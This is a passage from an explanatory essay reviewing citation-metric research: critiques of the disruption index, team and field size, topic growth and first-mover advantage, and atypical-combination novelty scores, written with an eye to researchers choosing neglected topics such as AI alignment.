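Park and colleagues had already tried to adjust for longer reference lists. One of their adjusted indices reduces R by the paper's number of references. Petersen and colleagues object that this barely changes anything. For example, if R is 3,000 and the paper has 30 references, R becomes 2,970.

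A better answer is to leave out R and use (F − B) / (F + B). In the 2025 reply, this version still falls by 16 percentile points in the Web of Science and by almost 10 in SciSciNet, with papers that lack references excluded. The share of papers scoring above 0 also falls, and growth in R can't explain either decline.

Growth in B might explain the decline in disruption scores. If each paper citing the focal paper has a 3% chance of also citing any given one of its references, independently, then about 74% of citing papers will cite none of them when the focal paper has 10 references. With 40 citing papers, F is about 30 and B about 10. If the focal paper has 30 references instead, only 40% of citing papers will cite none of them, so F is 16, B is 24 and the score is negative, even though the paper's contribution is the same. The real effect is probably smaller, because few later authors would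 cite the twentieth or thirtieth reference, which is often marginal.

Park and colleagues also compared the real literature with networks with randomly shuffled citations. In the shuffled networks, the version without R stayed flat, which they take as evidence that the real decline is substantive. But after shuffling, hardly any paper cites both the focal paper and one of its references, so B is close to 0 however long the reference lists are. This comparison therefore can't rule out longer lists as the cause of the decline.

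### Small and large teams

In the other well-known study that uses the index, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) concluded that small teams disrupt science and technology while large teams develop existing ideas. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), they studied 65 million papers, patents and software products, and counted teams of three or fewer as small.

Large teams tend to write papers with longer reference lists, so this result has the same weakness. Petersen and colleagues found that the relationship with team size was very small, and that it became positive at about eight co-authors. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, analysed 47 million papers. The average score was positive for papers with fewer than about 11 references and negative above that, because B's share of the total shrinks more slowly than F's as lists grow. They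 then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. After this change, larger teams scored higher than smaller ones.

Deleting references also changes which earlier work a paper appears to build on, so Huang and Xie use deletion as a diagnostic and propose a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for single-author papers to 0.25 for papers by teams of ten or more. The new measure also ranks prizewinning papers above ordinary ones far more reliably than the original index.

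Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, defend the earlier result, which Wu helped produce. They show that under the new measure, a paper can't score below 0 against a reference with fewer than half as many citations as it has. A famous paper therefore gets positive scores against most of its references, whether it replaced them or built on them. Their example is a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms, extending an earlier success with rubidium. The original index gives it −0.55, and the new measure gives it +0.61. This flaw also weakens the test on prizewinning papers, which tend to have many citations.

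Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Papers by teams were still more likely than papers by single authors to score in the bottom 5% on the original index. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but not the claim that small teams disrupt them. The two sides also disagree about whether the original index depends on the number of references. Lin and colleagues see no consistent trend, while Huang and Xie find that the index falls steeply up to about 30 references and changes little after that. Until this is settled, the 2019 result is a poor reason to prefer a small team.

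### Are large fields less disruptive?

Chu and Evans reported that large fields have a smaller share of papers scoring above 0 than small fields do, and a much smaller share of highly disruptive papers. Growth in R could explain only the second difference. In the earlier example with F = 30 and B = 10, raising R from 60 to 360 cuts the score from 0.2 to 0.05. The paper may then no longer count as highly disruptive, but it still scores above 0 because R doesn't affect the score's sign.

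If papers in large fields have longer reference lists, this could explain the first difference, because longer lists would move papers from F to B. This is plausible, since reference lists grew over the same decades as most fields did. A fair test would compare papers with equally long lists in small and large fields.

Missing reference lists could affect both differences. They are more common in older records, from years when most fields were smaller, and a cited paper without a list gets the maximum disruption score of 1. In Park and colleagues' Web of Science data, 4.3% of papers have that score. Chu and Evans used the same database and defined highly disruptive papers as the top 5%. If a similar share of their papers scored 1, those papers would make up most of the top 5%, and many might be there only because their references were missing.

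Missing reference lists less easily explain the difference in the share of papers above 0. That share is 13% in the largest fields and 49% in the smallest. For missing lists alone to produce this gap, around 40% of the papers in the small fields would have to lack references.

Some direct evidence also goes against an effect of field size. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) related disruption scores to the stock of papers in each field in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, a draft of their 2023 study. As the stock grew, papers became more disruptive, though patents became less so. A field's stock differs from its yearly output, and the scores included papers with no recorded references, so this doesn't refute Chu and Evans. But it makes Chu and Evans's disruption results weaker evidence about field size than their finding on the turnover of the most-cited papers, which doesn't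 use the disruption index.

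## Are papers cited more in small, large or growing fields?

On average, papers on small topics are cited as often as papers on large ones. A researcher who moves to a neglected topic will have fewer colleagues who might cite them, but also fewer papers competing for those citations. Papers in growing fields are cited more, because many more papers come out after them than alongside them.

### Why size cancels out

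Suppose a field publishes N papers this year and its output grows by a fraction g each year. In L years it will publish N(1 + g)^L papers. If each of those makes r references to this year's N papers, the average paper from this year receives

rN(1 + g)^L / N = r(1 + g)^L

The average doesn't depend on N. With r = 20 and L = 5, a field that doesn't grow averages 20 citations per paper, whether it publishes 50 papers a year or 50,000. The average is about 50 if output grows by 20% a year and less than 7 if it shrinks by 20% a year.

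The formula assumes that all citations come from within the field and that every reference goes back exactly L years. Real references go back anywhere from months to decades, and growth matters more for the older ones. Growth of 20% a year multiplies the citations a paper receives two years after publication by 1.4, and those it receives ten years after publication by 6.2.

Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, derived the same result for the journal impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. They split each field's average impact factor into a growth term and three terms for referencing habits. In 2004 the average was 4.76 in molecular and cell biology and 0.56 in mathematics, although the two fields had almost identical growth terms. The biology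 papers had 2.5 times as many references. The share of those references that went to papers from the previous two years was 2.4 times as large, and the share that went to journals in the database was 1.5 times as large. Multiplied together, these three differences account for the whole gap.

Across fields, growth explained only 4.5% of the variation in impact factors. Growth can still matter to someone choosing a topic. The growth terms of 48 of the 50 largest fields imply that their output was growing by less than 10% a year, while a narrow topic can double in a year or two. Impact factors also count only citations received soon after publication, when growth has had little effect. Based on the figures in *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science* (2013), growth of 20% a year raises an impact factor by 31%, but raises the citations a paper receives five years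 on by about 150%.

### Garfield on averages and records

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, the forerunner of the Web of Science, had made a similar argument decades earlier. In *Is the Ratio Between Number of Citations and Publications Cited a True Constant?* (1976), he tried to explain why his index contained about 1.7 references a year for every different item those references cited. He imagined a literature of 10,000 papers that grows by 10% in a year. The 1,000 new papers make ten references each, or 10,000 in total. If half of the existing papers receive at least one citation, 5,000 papers share the 10,000 references and get two each. In symbols, the ratio is

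C = GR / U

where G is the growth rate, R the number of references per paper and U the share of the literature that receives citations in a year. The size of the literature cancels, as N did above. Garfield's G differs from g, however, because it compares new papers with all the papers that already exist. A field that publishes the same number every year has g = 0, but its G is positive and slowly falls.

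Garfield (1998), in *The Use of Journal Impact Factors and Citation Analysis*, called it a myth that a field's size largely determines its journals' impact factors. His example was the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, which had published more articles over 20 years than any other journal but ranked only 85th by impact factor. This is limited evidence about fields, because a journal's size isn't a field's size. He attributed average impact mainly to how many references authors cite and how recent those references are. But he said a large literature does produce more "Citation Classics", his name for exceptionally highly cited papers.

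Patience, Patience and colleagues (2017), in *Citation analysis of scientific categories*, studied the 500 most-cited articles from 2010–2014 in each of 236 Web of Science categories. They found that average citations to these articles rose with the square root of the number of articles in the category. With the age of references and level of funding held constant, the top articles in a category four times as large had about twice as many citations.

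This could happen even if being in a large category gives a paper no advantage. Like Chu and Evans's top 50, a list of 500 covers a much smaller share of a large category than of a small one, and Patience and colleagues warn that this exaggerates the differences. Suppose the share of papers above a given citation count is the same in every category and falls to a quarter when the count doubles. A category four times as large then has four times as many papers above any count, so its 500th most-cited paper has twice as many citations as the smaller category's. The square-root pattern therefore appears even though a paper has the same chance of reaching any given count in either category. So a large field's famous papers are a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect, especially since a new paper's chance of joining the canon is lower there.

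### Topics that grow after publication

The most direct test of growth comes from Sjögårde and Didegah (2022), in *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*. They used an algorithm to sort about 30 million publications into roughly 118,000 citation clusters, which served as topics. They then studied 94,349 articles and reviews from 2015 in eight disciplines, counting citations up to March 2021. A topic's growth ratio was its output in 2016–2018 divided by its output in 2013–2015, so a ratio of 2 means output doubled between the two periods.

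Many papers receive few or no citations, so the study used a two-part regression instead of an ordinary one. The first part estimates how growth changes the odds that a paper receives more than three citations. The second covers only the papers that do, and estimates how many additional citations are associated with growth at different points in the distribution, such as the median. Both parts control for the journal's impact factor, the number of authors and the number of references.

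The table gives the results of the first part. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double when the growth ratio rises by 1.

| Discipline | Average citations per paper | Average growth ratio | Odds ratio for more than three citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology and cognitive neuroscience | 19.4 | 1.1 | 3.00 |
| Plant science and agriculture | 18.8 | 1.1 | 2.61 |
| Chemistry and chemical engineering | 46.2 | 1.6 | 2.41 |
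| Education | 10.9 | 1.2 | 2.36 |
| Earth science | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.14 |
| Infectious disease and microbiology | 17.2 | 1.2 | 1.88 |
| Computational science and electronics | 12.0 | 1.4 | 1.86 |
| Political science and economics | 9.9 | 1.2 | 1.68 |

Growth helped in all eight disciplines, but these odds ratios are for an unusually large difference in growth. If 75% of papers on a stable topic pass three citations, the ratios imply that 83% to 90% would do so on a topic whose output doubles. For more typical growth of a fifth over the three years, they imply only 77% to 79%. The advantage is larger among highly cited papers. In chemistry, a one-unit rise in the growth ratio went with about 13 more citations at the median and about 30 more at the 90th percentile.

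The true effect could be larger or smaller. Growth in a topic tends to raise the impact factors of journals that publish on it, so controlling for the impact factor removes part of the effect. But the algorithm grouped papers into topics using citations made up to 2021, so papers that cite a popular 2015 paper can be placed in its topic, which then appears to grow because the paper was popular. Sjögårde and Didegah also left out topics with 15 or fewer papers in either three-year period, since their growth ratios are unstable. This excludes the most neglected topics, including any that started with almost no papers and grew quickly.

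*Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) found a similar pattern. Of the papers whose closest neighbours belonged to a fast-moving line of research, 29.1% became highly cited, 1.6 times the share for papers in settled areas.

Covid-19 research is an extreme case that allows a rough check of the formula. *The effect of the rapid growth of covid-19 publications on citation indicators* (Sjögårde, 2022) counted 31,789 covid papers from 2020 and 74,064 from 2021, a rise of 133%. The 2021 papers made about 30 references each, of which 37%, or about 11, were to papers from 2020. If all 11 were to covid papers, the formula gives 11 × 2.33, or about 26 citations per covid paper from 2020, compared with 11 if there had been no growth. This estimate excludes citations made during 2020 and citations from papers on other subjects. In general medicine, covid papers from 2020 averaged about 55 citations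 by the end of 2021, compared with 3.5 for other papers.

The boom also lowered the field-normalised scores of unrelated papers. Sjögårde gives the example of a cancer paper that has 14 citations and is in the same category. Its score is 4 if the category average leaves out covid papers and about 1.8 if it includes them. A researcher on a less active topic can therefore score lower in an evaluation because papers on a neighbouring topic became highly cited.

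### How much do the first papers gain?

The formula treats all papers from the same year alike. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) asked how citations depend on a paper's place in the order of publication. He used a preferential attachment model, in which a new paper is more likely to cite earlier papers that already have more citations. A small constant added to each citation count lets uncited papers be cited too. The model doesn't include paper quality. The first papers on a topic collect citations because there is nothing else to cite, and those citations lead to more.

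If t is a paper's place in the order, from 0 for the first paper to 1 for the latest, the model predicts that it will have on average

a(t^(−b) − 1)

citations. Newman tested this on 2,407 physics papers about the theory of networks, a topic that physicists had barely touched before the late 1990s. He chose the two constants to match the overall spread of citations, which gives a = 6.38 and b of about 0.78, and then checked whether the same constants predicted how citations fell with publication order. They did so quite well. The first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations and the next 10% averaged 26, although they came out only a little later.

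With these constants, the first-mover advantage depends heavily on how much the topic grows. The model predicts about 5 citations for the tenth paper on a topic if the topic stops at 20 papers (t = 0.5), about 32 if it reaches 100, and about 225 if it reaches 1,000.

Newman found an advantage of similar size in 24 years of papers on strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter in particle physics. He found none for adult neural stem cells, where early papers had more citations only in proportion to their age. He thinks this is because these papers belong to a larger, older literature on neural stem cells, so their authors were never alone in their field. A new alignment topic could be in the same position if its researchers mostly cite, and compete with, the general machine learning literature.

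The choice of topics makes the first-mover advantage look more dependable than it is. Newman built each dataset from well-known founding papers and the papers that cite them, so a topic that nobody followed up could not appear. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) has the same problem. It compares the founding paper on scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links, with 692 later papers that have the term in their titles. The founding paper has 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the later papers predicts. But at most 6% of its citations come from those 692 papers, so most come from outside the narrow topic it started.

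Early papers may be cited more partly because they are better. Newman showed that a model without quality fits the average citation counts, but he didn't measure quality. The low-hanging-fruit argument implies that early papers are better, since the first people on a topic should find the most valuable results. Being early and being better would both bring more citations, so we can't conclude from the averages that early papers gain citations regardless of their content.

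The exceptions to the model suggest that content matters. More early papers had few citations than the model predicted, so being early did not guarantee many citations, and some late papers did far better than predicted. One 2006 paper with only 63 citations was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for papers published around the same time. The most-cited paper in the dataset, with 2,623 citations, was 7.1 standard deviations above the average for its own period.

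### Topics that peak or fade

In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) followed fields through both their rise and their decline. They used about 1.5 million papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, and the subject tags authors gave them. Of 175 fields, they kept the 72 that had at least ten years of data and a single peak well inside the period. They measured each field by its share of all arXiv papers and divided its life into creation, adoption, peak, early decay and late decay.

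Papers from the adoption stage, roughly those between the first 2.5% and the first 16% of a field's papers, received the most citations. The pattern was similar when Singh and colleagues counted only citations from the first five years, so the extra time older papers had to collect citations doesn't fully explain it. This suggests an advantage to being early but not first, which is compatible with Newman's result, because his first 10% of papers would include both the creation stage and much of the adoption stage. The low counts for the very first papers may be partly an artefact, since the study counted only citations from other arXiv papers, and the site was small in its early years.

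This analysis includes only fields that reached a peak, so it too leaves out topics that never caught on. Thelwall and Sud (2020), in *Do new research issues attract more citations?*, come closer to including them. In 25 subject categories, they identified words that were more common in one year's titles, abstracts and keywords than in those of the previous four years, then counted citations to the papers containing them. Papers on new issues were usually cited more than other papers in some subjects, such as organic chemistry, but less in others, such as history. Some of the trending words reflected changes in style or national focus rather than new topics, which makes the comparison less precise.

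They suggest that the low counts may come from temporary bursts of interest, caused by an outside event such as a disease outbreak or by a decision within the field such as a journal's special issue. The formula shows why such bursts would reduce citations. If a special issue produces 20 papers on a topic and only five appear in later years, all later citations to the 20 from within the topic have to come from those five. Covid papers were cited so often because the outbreak continued and the number of papers more than doubled the next year.

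Early work on a small topic therefore gains citations mainly if the topic later grows, and we can't tell from today's number of papers whether it will. Sjögårde and Didegah could calculate growth ratios for 2015 papers only because they knew what happened by 2018. Merit has some influence on growth, since a good early paper may be why other researchers join. But part of the gain goes to whoever happens to publish first, even if somebody else would have written much the same paper a few months later.

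## Do unusual combinations of ideas lead to highly cited work?

Researchers can't foresee whether a small topic will grow, but they can choose which ideas to combine. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), the best-known large study of such choices, examined 17.9 million papers published between 1950 and 2000. The papers most likely to become highly cited drew mostly on sources that are often cited together and added a few that rarely are. Papers with unusual combinations but without that conventional base did little better than average.

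### How the novelty score works

The method treats a paper's reference list as a record of the ideas it combines, and treats journals as areas of knowledge. It has five steps:

1. List every pair of references in the paper. A paper with n references has n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Replace each reference with the journal that published it, so each pair of references becomes a pair of journals.
3. Count how often each pair of journals occurs in the reference lists of all papers from the same year.
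4. Estimate how often the pair would occur by chance. Uzzi and colleagues made ten scrambled copies of the whole citation network by repeatedly swapping the targets of two citations. Every paper keeps its number of references, its number of citations and the dates of both, but what it cites becomes random.
5. Compare the two counts.

The score for a pair of journals is

z = (observed − expected) / σ

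where "expected" is the average count across the ten scrambled copies and σ is the standard deviation. A score above 0 means that authors cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict. A score below 0 marks an atypical combination.

Raw co-citation counts would mislead because heavily cited journals often appear together by chance. For example, the references of a 1980 chemistry paper on compounds from cannabis include two journal pairs with similar counts. That year, papers cited *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* 454 times, and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* together with *Life Sciences* 469 times. Chance alone would produce 256 co-citations for the first pair and 3,147 for the second, so the first is conventional, with a score of 21.55, and the second is atypical.

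Uzzi and colleagues reduce each paper's scores to two numbers. The median measures conventionality, and a paper counts as highly conventional if its median is in the top half of all papers. The 10th percentile describes the paper's most unusual pairs, and a paper counts as highly novel if this number is below 0.

As an invented example, suppose a paper cites four articles from journal A and one from journal B, which makes six A–A pairs and four A–B pairs. If authors cited two articles from A together 4,500 times that year, and chance predicts 1,500 with a σ of 20, each A–A pair scores 150. If they cited A with B 60 times, and chance predicts 100 with a σ of 10, each A–B pair scores −4. The median of the ten scores is 150 and the 10th percentile is −4. Half of papers in the 1990s had a median below 99.5, so this paper would count as highly conventional, and its negative 10th percentile would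 also make it highly novel.

In a list of n references, one unusual reference appears in n − 1 of the pairs, or 2/n of them. If all of those pairs score below 0, that reference alone makes a paper with fewer than 20 references "highly novel". A paper with 30 references needs two such references.

### Which papers became hits

In this study a hit is a paper in the top 5% of the whole database by citations after eight years. Fields whose members cite a lot therefore supply more than their share of hits. The table covers papers from 1990 to 2000.

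| Conventionality | Novelty | Share of papers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6.7% | 9.11% |
| High | Low | 44% | 5.82% |
| Low | High | 26% | 5.33% |
| Low | Low | 23% | 2.05% |

Papers that combined high conventionality with high novelty became hits at nearly twice the average rate of 5%. Papers with high novelty but low conventionality became hits 5.33% of the time, slightly less often than conventional papers without high novelty.

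Novelty was associated with a higher hit rate at both levels of conventionality, though, and papers with neither quality had the lowest hit rate. The group with the highest hit rate is small, so it produced only about 12% of all hits. Conventional papers without unusual pairs produced about half.

Differences between fields don't explain the whole pattern. Uzzi and colleagues split the papers into 33 groups by conventionality and number of authors, and compared papers only with others from the same subfield. Novel papers had a higher hit rate than other papers in all 33 groups. Hit rates rose with conventionality up to about the 85th to 95th percentile, then fell. The results were similar when they adjusted for the number of references, and when they measured novelty at the 1st, 5th or 20th percentile. At the 30th percentile or higher, the link between novelty and hits disappeared.

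The share of papers with high novelty rose with team size, from 36.1% for single authors to 39.8% for pairs and 49.7% for three or more authors. The larger teams' papers were just as conventional as the rest. Larger teams also had higher hit rates at almost every mix of novelty and conventionality, which suggests that they have other advantages, such as more colleagues who know the work.

None of this shows that adding unusual sources causes a paper to be cited more. Researchers who read widely may write better papers. One unusual reference can be enough to move a short paper into the best group, though we wouldn't expect that reference alone to bring the paper more citations.

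### Is it novelty or the choice of journals?

The scrambled networks ignore disciplines, so a physics paper can end up citing entomology or classical literature. *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) showed how much this distorts the comparison. Its set of applied physics papers contained one reference to genetics before shuffling and 1,496 after a single shuffle across the whole Web of Science. In reality, about 80% of the references in physical science papers go to other physical science papers, and in the life sciences the figure is about 90%.

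Almost any ordinary paper looks conventional compared with such a strange baseline. Fewer than 3% of papers from the 1990s had a median score below 0. The scores also depend on the size of the database. If every count doubles, the gap between observed and expected counts doubles, but σ grows only about 1.4-fold, so z-scores rise. The midpoint of papers' median scores rose from 69 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s, which may partly reflect the growth of the literature rather than a shift towards safer combinations.

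Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis in applied physics, immunology and metabolism, shuffling citations only within each literature. By their measure, this made the scrambled networks about half as far from real citation patterns. In applied physics, novel papers were more likely to be highly cited, but conventional ones were not. The reverse was true in immunology and metabolism. Which group of papers did best also depended on the cut-offs for hits and novelty. Three literatures are too few to establish a different general rule, but these results count against what Uzzi and colleagues call a "nearly universal pattern".

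Even in the original results, the pattern did not hold in every subfield. Papers that combined novelty with conventionality had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of 243 subfields and the lowest in 10.1%.

Bradley and colleagues recount a related problem that Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans raised in 2014. Boyack and Klavans found the same overall pattern in Scopus, but also strong effects of particular disciplines and journals. Three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations.

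A pair of journals can score as unusual even when the ideas it combines are closely related. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 1995 paper on tropical cyclones that cites both *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review*. Authors cited these journals together 2,226 times that year, fewer than the 3,779 expected by chance, so the pair scores −24.6. *Nature* paired with the *Journal of Climate* scores +47.3. A cyclone researcher who cites *Nature* and a weather journal is hardly combining distant ideas. The *Monthly Weather Review* pair scores negative because *Nature* receives citations from every field, which raises the expected count for all its pairs.

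Mukherjee and colleagues also present geography as an exception, a field where mixing novel and conventional sources does not lead to high impact. Their evidence for this is weak because it compares geography with other fields. They report that the top 5% of geography papers have fewer citations than the top 5% in economics and physics, and that geography papers are less conventional. To support the claim, they would need to compare mixed papers with other papers within geography.

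A deeper objection is that the score may measure interdisciplinarity instead of novelty. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues tested novelty indicators on 230,854 articles published in eight physics journals between 1985 and 2005. They compared the scores with established measures of interdisciplinarity and found that atypicality overlapped with them. They also checked the scores against papers linked to Nobel Prizes and other milestones. An alternative indicator, which counts a combination as novel only when it first appears, distinguished poorly between novel and ordinary papers. Fontana and colleagues conclude that policy evidence based on these measures needs to be reassessed.

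Uzzi and colleagues examined this overlap and found that only 40.1% of journal pairs from different fields were atypical in the 1990s, so the score does more than detect a mixture of disciplines. For example, *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* belong to different fields, but their score of 3,386 means the pair is not atypical. But fewer than 10% of pairs from the same field were atypical, so a paper that crosses fields is much more likely to look novel, even if its method has been routine in one of them for decades.

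The score also covers only journals. *Innovation by Displacement* reports no novelty score for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, because that paper mainly cites conference proceedings. Much AI alignment work would be hard to score for the same reason.

### Later and less certain rewards

Average hit rates are a poor measure of the risk a researcher takes. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) applied a stricter measure of novelty to all Web of Science research articles from 2001. A paper counted as novel only if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scored higher if the two were far apart. Highly novel papers had more variable citation counts than other papers. They were less likely to be top-cited in their first few years, but more likely to be among the top 1%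 in the long run.

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* measures the delay in 34 million papers. It treats research topics as concepts, and links two concepts when a paper first covers both. Papers that made a new link received 1.9% fewer citations than other papers in the first five years, but 6.0% more over twenty years. A small subset of these papers, described below, received 6.1% fewer and 31.4% more over the same periods. In both cases, the early deficit became an advantage after about eight years.

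Uzzi and colleagues also counted citations over eight years. Novel papers might have looked better over a longer period and worse over five years. Judging researchers by their recent citations relies on a short period, so it might undervalue novel work.

Extreme delayed recognition is rare. *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2022) reports an early estimate that 0.01% of papers have a burst of attention after ten years of neglect, and later work that suggested about 0.1%. The paper used the Sleeping Beauty Index, which is high for papers that get few citations at first and many later. Among papers from 1970, the index levelled off within a decade for conventional papers but kept rising for atypical ones. However, the overall correlation between atypicality and the index was only 0.08, so atypicality is a poor reason to expect that a particular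 ignored paper will eventually be recognised.

A 1991 paper on optical coherence tomography, a way to image tissue with light, appeared in *Science*, but the technique took more than a decade to become standard in eye medicine. The paper's first author received a Lasker Prize in 2023. Such stories are easy to find because the papers succeeded. Databases of published work have a similar bias because they omit projects that never led to a paper.

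In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans built a network of chemicals from millions of biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals when an abstract mentioned both. They classified papers by whether each one introduced new chemicals or links, or returned to known ones. Innovative papers were rarer and more likely to be highly cited, but the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of publishing nothing. Prizewinners took this risk more often, so Foster and his co-authors suggest that scientists take it for a chance of exceptional recognition.

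The hit rates from Uzzi and colleagues show how much this could matter. Published papers have a hit rate of 5.82% if they use only conventional combinations and 9.11% if they add unusual ones. If 80% of conventional projects end in a publication, 100 of them would produce about 4.7 hits. Projects that add unusual combinations would match that if 51% of them were published. If fewer were, 100 conventional projects would produce more hits than 100 unusual ones, even though the unusual ones would still have the higher hit rate among published papers.

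Reviewers can add to the risk. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl organised a grant competition at a leading medical school and randomly assigned 142 researchers to evaluate 150 proposals, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They measured novelty by how many pairs of medical subject terms in a proposal had never appeared together in the published literature. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise.

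Random assignment makes the result about expertise convincing, because the same proposal went to evaluators who were close to its subject and others who were not. The result about novelty is harder to interpret, because a proposal is equally novel whoever reads it. Highly novel proposals might have scored lower because they were weaker. If they were as good as the rest, researchers with unusual ideas are at a disadvantage before they publish anything, and citation data can't show this.

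### What newer measures change

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (2023), Feng Shi and James Evans measured novelty with a predictive model instead of a comparison with scrambled citations. They trained the model on earlier papers to predict which combinations of keywords and of cited journals would appear next. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. The model considers whole combinations instead of separate pairs, and it uses what a paper is about as well as what it cites. Across tens of millions of papers and patents, surprising work was more likely to reach the top 10% by citations. This supports a link between novelty and attention without relying on the unrealistic scrambled baseline. Many of the surprising papers came from authors who published outside their own field.

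*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* examines which new combinations of concepts matter. Most new links between concepts have no special effect on the network's structure. A few directly link two concepts that were already connected through a chain of others, which closes the chain into a ring around an empty space that the study calls a knowledge gap.

Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper on computing with DNA is an example. Earlier papers had connected computational work on DNA to a route-finding problem indirectly, through DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits. Adleman linked the two directly by using DNA to solve a case of the problem. In 1997 another paper closed the gap by linking DNA computing to Boolean circuits.

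More than a quarter of papers make a new link without opening a gap, and only 0.84% open a gap. Gap-opening papers had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations than papers with no new link. Papers with a new link but no gap had no such advantage, and they were less likely than papers with no new link to reach the top 5% to 20%. Gap-opening papers also had an advantage in five other databases. In four of these, ordinary new links helped too, though usually less. New combinations are therefore common, and making one predicts little by itself about how well a paper will do.

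Gap-opening papers had 2.31 authors on average, fewer than other papers, while Uzzi and colleagues found more novelty in larger teams. Small teams may be better at one kind of novelty and worse at the other, but nobody has tested the two measures against each other on team size.

Newer studies have found conflicting relationships between novelty and disruption. Lin and colleagues found that 61% of highly atypical papers had a disruption index above 0, compared with 36% of conventional papers. They also found that the index takes about ten years to settle. *Innovation by Displacement*, which shares two authors with that study and covers 41 million papers, reports instead that papers with more novel sources have a lower disruption index, across broad fields, periods and team sizes.

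The two studies' results may differ partly because they define novelty differently. Lin and colleagues used the median score, so a paper counts as highly atypical only if most of its pairs are unusual, and only 2.3% of papers qualify. *Innovation by Displacement* used the 10th percentile, so a mostly conventional paper with a few odd references can count as novel. The first kind of paper might disrupt earlier work while the second extends it. Both studies also depend on an index with known faults, and Lin and colleagues found an overall correlation of only −0.05 between typicality and disruption.

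*Innovation by Displacement* seeks stronger causal evidence by comparing two versions of each of 2,461 papers, such as a conference paper and a later journal article. When the sources became more novel between versions, the disruption index tended to fall. But authors often add references when they revise a paper. In the study's example, the first version has 11 references and the second has 47. Longer reference lists can lower the index by themselves, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

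The study's case histories are more useful, because they show that important work can have ordinary sources. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers cites seven works, all standard reading for a logician of the time, and its novelty score is firmly conventional. Four of nine breakthrough papers with a novelty score fall on the conventional side. *Innovation by Displacement* concludes that disruption identifies breakthroughs better than novelty does. But that comparison favors disruption, because the scientists who nominated the nine papers had been asked for disruptive ones.

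The study also reports that novel papers attract attention quickly, but it compares them with highly disruptive papers, which take even longer to be recognised. This need not contradict the evidence of delay, because novel papers could be recognised more slowly than conventional papers and still faster than disruptive ones.

### Novel papers and neglected topics

A novelty score measures how unusual a paper's combination of ideas is, not how neglected its topic is, so a paper can be novel on a crowded topic or conventional on a neglected one.

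The discovery of DNA's structure is an example of novelty on a competitive topic. James Watson and Francis Crick were competing with Linus Pauling, who had just proposed a different structure. Their 1953 paper cited an unusual mix of sources, including the *Journal of Geophysical Research* together with the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, a pair that scores −26.7. Smaller fields aren't necessarily more novel. In geography, for example, only about 25% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a 10th-percentile score below 0, compared with about 41% across all of science.

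The z-score is also bad at detecting novelty in small literatures. In 1995, papers across the whole Web of Science cited *Geographical Analysis* together with the *Journal of Climate* only three times. The count expected by chance was 2.2, so the pair scores +0.74 and counts as slightly conventional. If a paper is the first to cite two small journals together, and the pair appears once in ten scrambled copies, the expected count is 0.1 and σ is about 0.3. The paper itself makes the observed count 1, so the score is about +3, and a new combination looks more common than chance. A pair can score well below 0 only if its expected count is high, which usually means that at least one of the journals is heavily cited.

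The study of knowledge gaps comes closest to connecting novelty with neglect. Gap-opening papers link newer concepts that have appeared in fewer earlier papers, and those concepts then grow more in popularity than the ones in other papers. Such papers make up a larger share of the literature in slow-moving fields such as history and art than in medicine or biology, though large, fast-moving fields such as medicine and computer science still produce many of them because they publish so much. A concept may also be rare in the database because it isn't useful, so rarity doesn't necessarily mean neglect in the sense that matters to someone choosing a problem.

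A researcher could therefore move to a neglected alignment topic and still write a paper that is conventional by every measure here, by applying a standard machine learning method and citing the usual papers. The studies of atypical combinations are about choices like bringing in a method from ecology, which a researcher could do while staying on the most crowded topic in the field. They don't compare papers on crowded and neglected topics, so the higher hit rate for novel papers isn't evidence that neglected topics are more likely to produce highly cited work.

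## How do researchers fare when they enter an unfamiliar area?

Moving to a neglected topic may mean learning a new literature, and papers that draw on sources new to their authors get fewer citations on average. Some newcomers do much better than that average. After leading life scientists died, outsiders moved into their subfields, and the number of highly cited papers there rose.

### Measuring a pivot

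Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measure a pivot by comparing the journals a new paper cites with the journals its author cited over the previous three years. They count the references to each journal, which gives one list of numbers for the earlier work (a) and one for the new paper (b). Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

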